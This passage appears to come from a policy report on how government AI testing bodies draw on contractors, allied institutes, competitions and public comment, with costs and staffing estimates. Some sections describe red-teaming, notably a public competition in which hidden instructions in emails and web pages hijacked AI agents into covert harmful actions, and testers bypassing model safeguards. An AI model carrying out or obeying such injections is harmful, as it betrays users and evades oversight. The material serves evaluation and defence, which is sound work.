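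For its share of the work, SecureBio will supply ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where the existing tests leave gaps, and compare the models' performance with that of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract from the American center for similar evaluations, and that experience should save the Commission time. But the two governments are drawing on the same few biologists, so adding up their lists of partners would overstate how much help there is.

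The sum is modest for so many duties. Spread evenly over three years and six lots, it comes to about €500,000 per lot per year. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, the tender would pay for about 20 people in total, or three or four per lot, with nothing left for software, laboratories or computing. That would still add about 50% to a safety unit of just over 40 people.

The contractors can't replace that unit. Where a threshold is set may later affect whether a company is fined, and the Commission itself would have to defend the threshold. The EU AI Office was also hiring in the same field in which it was buying help. In a July 2026 recruitment notice for contract agents (employees on limited terms), it wrote that its own team designs "the tools, methodologies and evaluation framework" for enforcing the Act (EU AI Office, 2026). That summer it also invited experts to a workshop on what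 qualifications to require of external evaluators, asking for people with experience of red-teaming, uplift studies and tests that look inside a model. It needs much the same skills to judge its contractors.

### What partners cost the agency in staff time

A contract's price doesn't include the time the agency's own specialists spend on it, which starts before anyone signs. Eighteen organisations bid for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, and quality counted for 70% of the score. If two specialists each spent three hours on every bid, that would take 108 hours, or almost three weeks of one person's time. An agency can avoid reviewing bids by choosing a supplier without competition, as Britain did in 2023, but it then has to know the field well enough to choose correctly.

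The agency also needs someone to write the specification who knows which steps in making a weapon are hard and whether a model could help with them. Otherwise, a request for "chemistry questions" could produce an undergraduate exam. UK AISI promised Deloitte "detailed guidance" for each deliverable, and Imperial was to develop its trial "in close iteration" with the institute. Both arrangements require many hours of meetings and comments from UK AISI's scientists. If the supplier will see held-out questions or secret information about threats, the agency must also arrange vetting and secure systems.

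Checking contractors' work probably takes more of an agency's time than any other part of outsourcing. Suppose a contractor delivers 600 questions and a specialist needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 200 hours, or more than five weeks, while checking a random tenth takes 20 hours. If 30 questions are faulty, the sample will contain three of them on average, which is enough to show that something is wrong but leaves 27 faulty questions in the test. Even UK AISI's own staff gave some agents faulty instructions in the July 2026 tests, so an agency can't assume a task works because an expert wrote it.

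An agency can hire a firm to handle payments, schedules and paperwork, as UK AISI did for its evaluation fund. This frees the agency's scientists from administration, but they still have to judge whether a virology question measures anything dangerous.

CAISI would probably run out of money before supervisors if it hired contractors, but not if it relied on unpaid partners. If one specialist can supervise five outsiders, six of the center's roughly 26 technical staff could supervise 30. At the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for an employee, 30 contractors would cost $10.5 million a year, more than the center's whole regular appropriation. Partners under a CRADA charge no fees but need just as much supervision, so with enough of them, the center's staff could spend most of their time managing other people's research.

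The Taskforce got useful work from outsiders in 2023 with hardly any staff, but it had a fixed deadline in the Bletchley summit, money to spend and a few senior people who knew the field. A small agency without such people would do best to buy things that are easy to check. It can check a hacking exercise by confirming that it has a working solution, and thousands of users will report faults in popular testing software. Red-teaming is much harder to buy well. If a contractor spends three weeks attacking a model and finds nothing, the agency needs a skilled attacker of its own to tell whether the model is secure or the contractor wasn't very good.

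## How do agencies and governments divide the work among themselves?

Testing teams need some secret knowledge that contractors can't sell them, because only other parts of government have it. The American and British teams therefore get help from their own countries' security, energy and health agencies. They also share tests, translations and findings with allied institutes.

### The TRAINS taskforce

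In November 2024, US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA);
- the Department of Energy, with ten of the national laboratories it oversees;
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence agency, CISA;
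- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend experts and equipment, and they jointly develop tests and run attacks on AI models, in areas from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

The center needs the Department of Energy's laboratories to test, for example, whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Writing the questions requires knowing which steps defeat most attempts, and marking the answers requires knowing the right ones. Both kinds of knowledge are secret. A company can employ people with security clearances, but the government still decides what they may see and how they may use it. Scientists at some of the department's laboratories can both write the questions and mark the answers, because those laboratories design and maintain America's nuclear weapons.

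The center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, which suggests a simple division of labour in which the center deals with developers and runs the ordinary tests, and other agencies judge how the results relate to real threats. US AISI and UK AISI's joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 worked roughly like this, with other agencies doing some of the work that is hardest to give to contractors. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

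It is unclear how much the taskforce has done since. The center's news list at NIST includes the founding announcement but no test results in the taskforce's name. The taskforce may be keeping its results secret, or it may have done little. This matters because IFP's staffing estimate assumes that the energy and homeland security departments will share the weapons work, and the center probably can't make another agency lend its nuclear scientists whenever a new model arrives.

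### Testing for procurement, and help from Britain's cyber agency

Some agreements add to the center's work. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a March 2026 agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which officials can try chat assistants, coding tools and document summaries. According to MeriTalk, CAISI's role is to choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. The partners also planned guidelines for testing a system before an agency adopts it, and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards.

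A procurement test measures whether a model is useful and secure in office work, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could help a terrorist. The agreement takes up significant staff time for such a small center, but it could save time later if other agencies learn to run their own tests, as the AI Action Plan intends.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, helps UK AISI with attack scenarios. According to AISI, it also helped secure the institute's own test systems after the July 2026 incident. The agency routinely protects networks, so the institute could rely on its expertise without having to hire specialists quickly.

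### The joint American and British tests of 2024

In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1 before their release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and results. They had limited time to test o1, and only in an early version that lacked some of its final safeguards and had trouble using software tools. Staff adjusted the prompts, ran all the tests, fixed more faults and ran the tests again.

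The table gives each model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. The figures come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Apprentice" tasks from 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
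| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

*The o1 overview gives 36% for the apprentice tasks and the technical report gives 46%. Since 36% was also Claude's score a month earlier, someone may have copied it by mistake.*

The models ranked differently on the two sets of hacking challenges. On the American set, Claude came slightly behind the best comparison model and o1 came out ahead. On the British set, Claude was ahead and o1 was level or behind. Some of this is noise, since Claude's shortfall on the American set was one challenge out of 40. But o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, so its advantage may have depended on how much cryptography a test contained. A government with only one of these sets would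 have been too confident in its results.

Both institutes could routinely get past the version of Claude's safeguards they tested. US AISI used publicly known methods, and UK AISI added private ones. UK AISI kept its biology findings private both times, but US AISI published its own. US AISI found both models roughly as good as their best rivals, and better when they had specialist software.

### Joint work in 2026

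NIST lists only one joint American and British test from 2026, of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3. CAISI and UK AISI published the results on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before Moonshot had released the weights. They could run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

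One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. But it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was UK AISI's network simulation, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying the attack, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

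UK AISI and CAISI credit all the tests to both bodies, so readers can't tell which one ran each test. The network simulation is from the British institute and the charts are from the American center, which may reflect how they split the work. The two bodies compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards the testers had switched off. This is fair for measuring ability, but it makes those models look more dangerous than the public versions.

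The two governments also test some models separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's cyber ability as similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which matches the result the AI Security Institute got with its own tasks. The two teams largely agreed without running a shared test, and this provided some useful confirmation. It is less clear whether the repeated effort was worth the time, because CAISI could have spent those weeks on a model that nobody else had examined.

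Cooperation on American models is less visible. OpenAI says it has worked with both bodies to attack its safeguards against biological misuse and look for security flaws in its products. UK AISI's access to new models became less certain in September, when Kelly (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold them.

### The international network's exercises

Governments have shared the work most widely through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network has published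 three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after July 2025.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot | Safety across languages; cyber | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyber |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Singapore; UK for cyber |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (language part) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber, all unnamed |
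| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts, plus cyber tests | 156 per language, plus 119 hacking challenges |

The pilot used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, partly to see how well such tools could work together. In both the pilot and the later exercises, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes treated the lessons about method as more important than the scores.

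In the second exercise, Singapore ran the language tests, and other members translated prompts and checked answers in languages their staff spoke. Canada covered Cantonese and Farsi, for example, and Kenya covered Kiswahili. Another AI model graded the answers first. Adan and colleagues note that its grades differed from the human reviewers' grades 18.9% of the time in Japanese and 15% of the time in Telugu. A comparison between languages that relied on the automatic grades could therefore have been badly wrong.

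*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third exercise. The fraud and leak tests gave each agent simulated tools, such as email or file access. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but either had malicious instructions hidden in a file or left out something the agent should have asked about. The larger model behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Two AI judges disagreed with human judgments in 15% to 41% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually too lenient.

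For the cyber tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first agreed on identical settings, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than anything else. Rewording the prompts or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect overall.

### Can results from different teams be compared?

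The third exercise suggests that teams can compare results if they share nearly every detail of their tests, including those that seem too small to write down. One such detail was temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Raising it worsened one model's results but made little difference to the other's, probably because the two models had different limits on which words they could choose. Two teams could therefore report the same temperature and still test under different conditions.

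Faults in the test environment were a larger problem. On the easier set of hacking challenges, a keyword search found signs of missing files, failed connections and similar faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some tasks could be solved another way, so these faults did not cause all of those failures. But a team with better-maintained computers could get a higher score from the same model.

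Testing in several languages added complications. Translators had to change about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks, and if they translated a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Reviewers also disagreed about what counted as harm, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor. Each language had 156 tasks, each run only once, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

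The exercise found that extra attempts did little to reduce uncertainty after the fifth, which would justify UK AISI's later move from ten runs to five on its easier cyber tasks. It also found almost no benefit from giving the models more than a million tokens, but a year later UK AISI showed that newer models gained a great deal from budgets of up to 50 million tokens. A network that had fixed its token limit in 2025 would have produced results that were comparable but too low.

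The network has since put more effort into written guidance. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice, and the results include the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Writing guidance takes fewer resources than running another exercise, but people find some faults only when they try to run the same test.

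### The UK–Australia agreement and other bilateral deals

On 25 May 2026, Britain and Australia signed a memorandum under which their institutes will share information about frontier models, do joint research and develop good testing practice. The memorandum also allows for staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The announcement gives no budget or number of exchanges, and it includes no promise to share unreleased models.

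Australia is a sensible partner because it ran its own tests in both of the network's later exercises and, in the language exercise, drew on researchers from Data61, the data specialists at its national science agency, CSIRO. Staff could learn skills from an exchange that they can't learn from a written guide, such as how to recognise when a model is failing because of a bad prompt. But an institute that sends a specialist has one fewer for the length of the visit, unless the other sends someone in return.

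Britain made a similar agreement with Canada in 2024 that allows for secondments, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. In April 2026, after UK AISI tested Mythos, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would also work with France and Germany. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Working with more countries could spread good methods widely, but it also gives UK AISI more partners to teach.

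### What sharing saves

Sharing saves the most work when an evaluation covers many languages. In the third exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, which produced about 2,800 records for people to check. At 15 minutes per record, checking them would take one person 700 hours, or 19 weeks. Divided among nine participants, the work comes to about two weeks each. A single institute would also have had to find reviewers who understood both AI agents and Farsi, Korean or Kiswahili.

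Cooperation also reduces the work of building tests. The three institutes that ran the cyber tests used a version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, that the American center had already adapted, even though the United States did not take part in the exercise.

These savings don't necessarily help smaller partners test models on their own. Adan and colleagues coded each member's documented role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as running a model in any exercise. Published reports may leave out some of their work, and either country may have preferred its role. Still, a country that has only written tasks and checked answers may be unable to test the next model if its partners are busy.

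Secrecy limits what partners can share. UK AISI published no biology results from either 2024 test, and the network's exercises concentrated on fraud, leaks, language and public hacking challenges. Ten governments are unlikely to pool their knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Access to models is also limited, since a developer that shows one government an unreleased model hasn't agreed to show it to the others.

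Partners may also want different things. The American center has mostly published work on Chinese models, whereas UK AISI wants early access to American ones. Kenya's fraud tasks covered phishing and impersonation, which may matter more to its public than whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a company network. Joint exercises tend to cover subjects that all partners can discuss, so each government must still test for its most sensitive concerns itself.

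Shared tests can also spread the same error to every institute that uses them. One hacking challenge in the third exercise had instructions for the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts in one set to fail. Any institutes that reused the challenge without reading the transcripts would get the same misleadingly low score, and their matching results would make the score look more reliable.

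## What can open calls, competitions and public comment add?

Governments can also get help from people they have no agreement with, by inviting anyone to submit a model, an attack, a test or an opinion. Open calls add most when a computer can check the entries. In one three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. An agency can also learn things it didn't know from comments and complaints, but staff have to read and weigh each one.

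### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In an open evaluation campaign, a small government staff writes a test, keeps the questions private and scores the systems that outsiders submit. NIST has run such campaigns for decades. The organisers of TIDES, an early campaign on language technology, concluded in NIST's *Lessons Learned* that they had to minimise the work for participants.

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched on 27 July 2026, invites outsiders to supply the test data as well. NIST's road map (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules and the participation agreement may enter. NIST protects the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for material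 that is sensitive but not secret.

AITE started with three tests, in which models receive text and images and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and scoring.

| Subject | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error (the average squared gap between the model's answer and the right one) |
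| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost (a weighted mix of missed events and false alarms) |

NIST plans to publish a leaderboard showing each model's name, score and a measure of uncertainty. The genome test is large enough to distinguish models with similar scores. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. But NIST warns in its *FAQs* that with so few tests, a model's results may not carry over to other data or tasks.

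None of the three tests concerns weapons or cyberattacks. AITE belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not to CAISSI, so it does not yet help cover the dangers CAISSI is responsible for. The method could help, because another agency could supply sensitive data without running the tests itself. Secret data would still need a different system.

AITE is also very small so far. It began with results from a single model, and in the first phase NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of new tests and models. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests with full automation. Until then, it will test models in order of arrival, "as capacity allows". The laboratory in charge has lost nearly a quarter of its staff. NIST will choose the early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which saves time but may favour simple tasks over important ones.

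Voluntary entry could distort the leaderboard, since a developer that expects a poor score can stay away. NIST intends to test open models itself, which can reduce this problem. Even when the test data is private, a developer can game the leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best, which fits the model to the test without the developer seeing a question.

### A public red-teaming competition

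Red-teaming competitions invite the public to attack AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one hosted by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. Participants tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it.

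Participants attacked 13 models and submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3% of all attempts, including those not submitted. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

A small team could easily have missed the weaknesses of the strongest model, Opus 4.5. At a success rate of 0.5%, a team that made 100 similar attempts would have a 61% chance of finding no weakness. The participants made about 12,000 attempts on the model and broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

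The large collection of attacks also revealed patterns across models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a weakness that many developers share. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Governments therefore learn more from one successful attack on a well-defended model than from many on a poorly defended one.

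Dziemian and colleagues note, however, that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Of the five attack families that worked most widely, four were each the work of one person. The competition may have been useful mainly because it found those people, and an agency that already employed them might not have needed the other 460. UK AISI seems to have seen that a competition could help it find such people. According to Gray Swan, the ten participants who broke the models most often in a larger competition in spring 2025 could get fast-tracked job interviews at the institute.

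That earlier competition drew almost 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan (2025) reported prize money of $171,800. US AISI joined the competition as a co-judge only four days before it ended.

Prizes buy a lot of attempts. The $40,000 for the later competition works out at about 15 cents per attempt. At IFP's rates, the same sum would pay one American evaluator for six weeks. The full cost was higher, because someone also had to design the scenarios, pay for computing and analyse the results. Automatic judging kept staff time down. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model graded the agent's final answer. At two minutes each, judging the 67,634 submissions by hand would have taken about 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

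The success rates are a poor guide to how often real attacks would work. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Most of the models also ran with their "thinking" mode switched off. Participants chose to enter and chose their targets, and someone who enjoys puzzles and wants a prize may try different things from a criminal gang with months to prepare. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since most faced 130 to 160 different attackers.

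Public events can also bring in skills that an agency is unlikely to think of hiring for. *IMDA's SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares attempts in English and Khmer to get a model to reveal protected information. Participants needed more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, while a simple question worked at once in Khmer. This is a single comparison, but a testing team in London or Washington may have no Khmer speakers.

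The organisers of the agent competition published the test environment but withheld most of the attacks. They released 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, while UK AISI and CAISI received the full data, giving both governments a large private collection of attacks. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security tests. An open competition on biological weapons would be much harder to run safely, because a winning entry could itself be dangerous.

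### Community tests and bounties

UK AISI's Inspect software gives outsiders a common format for writing tests, so a test from one team can run on another team's computers. The institute set up a public collection called Inspect Evals with the Vector Institute in Canada and the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Contributors submit code, which the collection's maintainers review before accepting. The maintainers also ask contributors to compare their results with published ones, which can reveal errors in the code.

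Such a review can't establish that a test measures a real danger, because a faithful copy of a badly designed benchmark will still reproduce the published scores. An agency that wants to use a community test still needs a specialist to look at the questions. In 2025, the AI Security Institute worked on how robust existing benchmarks are. Because anyone can train a model on public tests, they are most useful for measuring general abilities and trying out new software. If volunteers maintain these tests, the institute's engineers have more time for the private ones.

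With a bounty, an agency pays outsiders only for work it accepts. In November 2024 UK AISI offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps AI agents perform better. Unlike a grant, a bounty costs the agency no prize money if the work turns out badly, but its staff must examine every entry. Good researchers may also prefer a grant because they don't want to work for weeks without knowing whether they will be paid.

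Organisers can use prizes to direct people towards neglected problems. The 2025 competition set aside $10,000 for cases in which a model wrongly refused a harmless request, a fault that people trying to break models would normally ignore. Another $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to break a model. That may have brought in some people who don't usually enter such contests.

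### The EU's evaluation rules, from draft to final text

Public comment can change the rules an agency follows when it tests models. The AI Act left much of the procedure for the European Commission's evaluations to later rules. The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Five comments had appeared by 13 March, including one that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, sent on the first day, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

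*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out seven recommendations from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August.

| Subject | Draft | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | May include all access that the provider's employees have | AI & Partners: only "necessary and proportionate" access | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but may still include employees' access |
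| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | — | At least 21 days |
| Outside experts' interests | No duty to declare them | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Each expert must make a declaration |
| Experts' past contracts with providers | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Uuk: stricter rules, reaching back three years, from August 2028 | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months |
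| Urgent measures against a model | Before proceedings open | Uuk: at any time | Before proceedings open |

The final text gave both commenters part of what they wanted. The Commission kept its broad access but, much as AI & Partners had asked, tied it to the purpose of the evaluation. Uuk wanted the Commission to be required to dismiss experts who lose their independence, and the final text allows dismissal but does not require it. The draft would have let the Commission make a provider "disable and remove" logging that could track the Commission's tests, but the final text mentions only disabling it.

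A change that matches a comment may have had another cause, because other people may have asked for the same thing and a committee of member states also had to give its opinion. Still, the comments gave the Commission useful material. Uuk compared the draft with the rules for experts at the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, work the Commission's lawyers would otherwise have had to do. To address the shortage of evaluators, Uuk also proposed that until August 2028, experts should be able to come straight from AI companies if they cut their current ties and did not work for a provider for 12 months after their appointment.

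The final rules should also save the AI Office some work by letting it make a single call for experts, keep a standing list and choose from that list without a new selection each time.

### Who comments on American drafts

In 2026, NIST asked for comments on at least four documents or questions about testing and securing AI. They included *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and others on agent security, automated benchmarks and the measurement of uplift. The uplift draft is open for comment for 90 days, from 24 November 2026 to 22 February 2027.

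Large organisations find it easiest to keep up with so many calls, while a university group has to take time from its research to respond. When US AISI asked for comments on its guidelines against misuse, the Software & Information Industry Association replied on behalf of nearly 400 companies (*Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024).

Companies also tend to recommend what they know and sell. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad support for giving AI agents digital identities that others can verify. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming service based on domains. Both ideas may well be good, and these companies know the technology better than NIST does. But the number of comments in favour would partly reflect how many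 firms sell such products.

Academic and civil rights groups also comment. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave NIST its researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are, which NIST could use without doing the experiments itself. Civil rights groups sent a joint letter on the same draft, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). A small group's comments can also have an effect. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) noted that the new version of the misuse guidelines had more detail on timelines, in line with its earlier feedback. Advocacy groups have an interest in claiming influence, but anyone can compare the two drafts to check whether the detail was added.

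NIST will probably learn most about its uplift draft from people who have recruited volunteers and run a trial. Few people have done this, and some of them already work for the agencies or their contractors. A hundred comments from people without that experience would take much longer to read and might add less.

### The NIST consortium

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined. It has few tests to show for its size. Work began in January 2024, but in July 2026 NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that activities would "resume in earnest" in August, so they must have slowed greatly or stopped. By then NIST had renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its purpose to include innovation and AI adoption.

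The consortium now has six groups. Four are to produce early drafts of testing standards, tools for labelling risks, a list of gaps in evaluation science, and templates for documenting models and data. Another will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on weaknesses of language models used for intelligence analysis. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, whose members are to share approaches to measurement.

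These are sensible tasks for a large group, since a standard works better if many organisations have agreed to it, but they do not add testing capacity. NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium, so adding members would not lead to more tests of new frontier models. Some of the members' work may have gone into NIST's guidelines without public credit, which would make the consortium more productive than it looks.

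Membership also creates a lot of paperwork. Each organisation normally signs a CRADA that names everyone who will take part, even those who help informally. The change of name and purpose required an amendment for every active member. If each amendment took two hours, 280 would take 560 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time. NIST's partnerships office does most of this work, rather than the evaluators, but a new team member can't start until the amendment is complete.

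Members can't easily tell outsiders what the consortium has achieved, because the agreement limits their own public statements about it to one approved paragraph. They may repost NIST's announcements, and NIST reviews any opinion pieces before publication.

### The EU's scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. It also appointed an Advisory Forum for companies, academics and civil society. Panel members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. According to the Commission, most are academics, no country has more than three, and each has published a declaration of interests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, chairs the panel.

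Unlike ordinary commenters, the panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk at EU level, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can then investigate the model, but it doesn't have to. An alert would at least make it harder for the office to ignore a danger while busy with other work. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how easily people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

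Under the July rules, the Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf without a call for applications. This could help it get a specialist quickly when a worrying model appears.

Most of the panel's 60 experts have other jobs. If each gave the panel ten days a year, the total would be 600 days, or roughly the work of three full-time staff. Some, such as Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Yoshua Bengio, already help governments in other ways, so the panel adds fewer than 60 new experts, though it gives the AI Office a better claim on their time.

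### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also receives reports from people who have seen a problem themselves. *The Enforcement Desk* (2026), an AI-written article on the news site Forkast, lists three channels for these reports: one for any person or organisation, one for whistleblowers in the industry, and one for downstream providers, meaning companies that build products on someone else's model.

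Downstream providers and AI company employees can notice things that a short evaluation would miss. A provider may see a model fail across thousands of customers. An employee may know that the company withheld a test result or uses a more dangerous model internally, which a tester with only the public version could not discover. Complaints can help a small team decide where to look, but they are a poor measure of how common a problem is, because popular models attract more complaints and some people complain about a competitor.

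Downstream providers also have a strong reason not to complain. Uuk points out that a company may depend on the provider it complains about, and that the provider could respond by raising prices or cutting off access. Uuk asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default. The final rules protect business secrets and "other confidential information" in general terms. They also give a downstream provider the chance to respond before the Commission closes a case that began with its complaint. However, anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the Commission may disclose those documents under its rules on access to the file, so a small company would want legal advice before sending any.

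## Can findings produced by outside partners be trusted?

Outside partners' findings are most trustworthy when the developer doesn't choose or pay the tester and someone rechecks part of the work. A government contract usually meets the first two conditions, but many of the best-known outside reviews of frontier models meet neither in full. The best evidence that these conditions matter comes from pollution audits in India, where changing who picked, paid and checked the auditors cut false reports by about 80%.

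### How a partner's findings can go wrong

Some partners also work for the companies whose models they help governments test. SecureBio, which has contracts in both Washington and Brussels, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISSI, sells training data to developers. A partner in this position could favour a client without falsifying anything, for example by writing slightly easier safeguard tests or by stopping its attacks on a model after two weeks instead of three.

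Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that government "has to be the one to make the analysis". Leaving the analysis to government is reasonable, but the choice of questions affects the result before any official sees it. Banning evaluators from working for both governments and developers would also cause problems. Evaluators learn how tests fail by working on developers' newest models, and there are so few specialists in AI and biology that a strict rule might leave a government with nobody to hire.

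Outside partners can also be biased toward reporting danger. A nonprofit that raises money to study dangerous AI may find it easier to raise more if it reports danger. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That much funding makes an evaluator less dependent on fees, but it still has to keep its funders interested.

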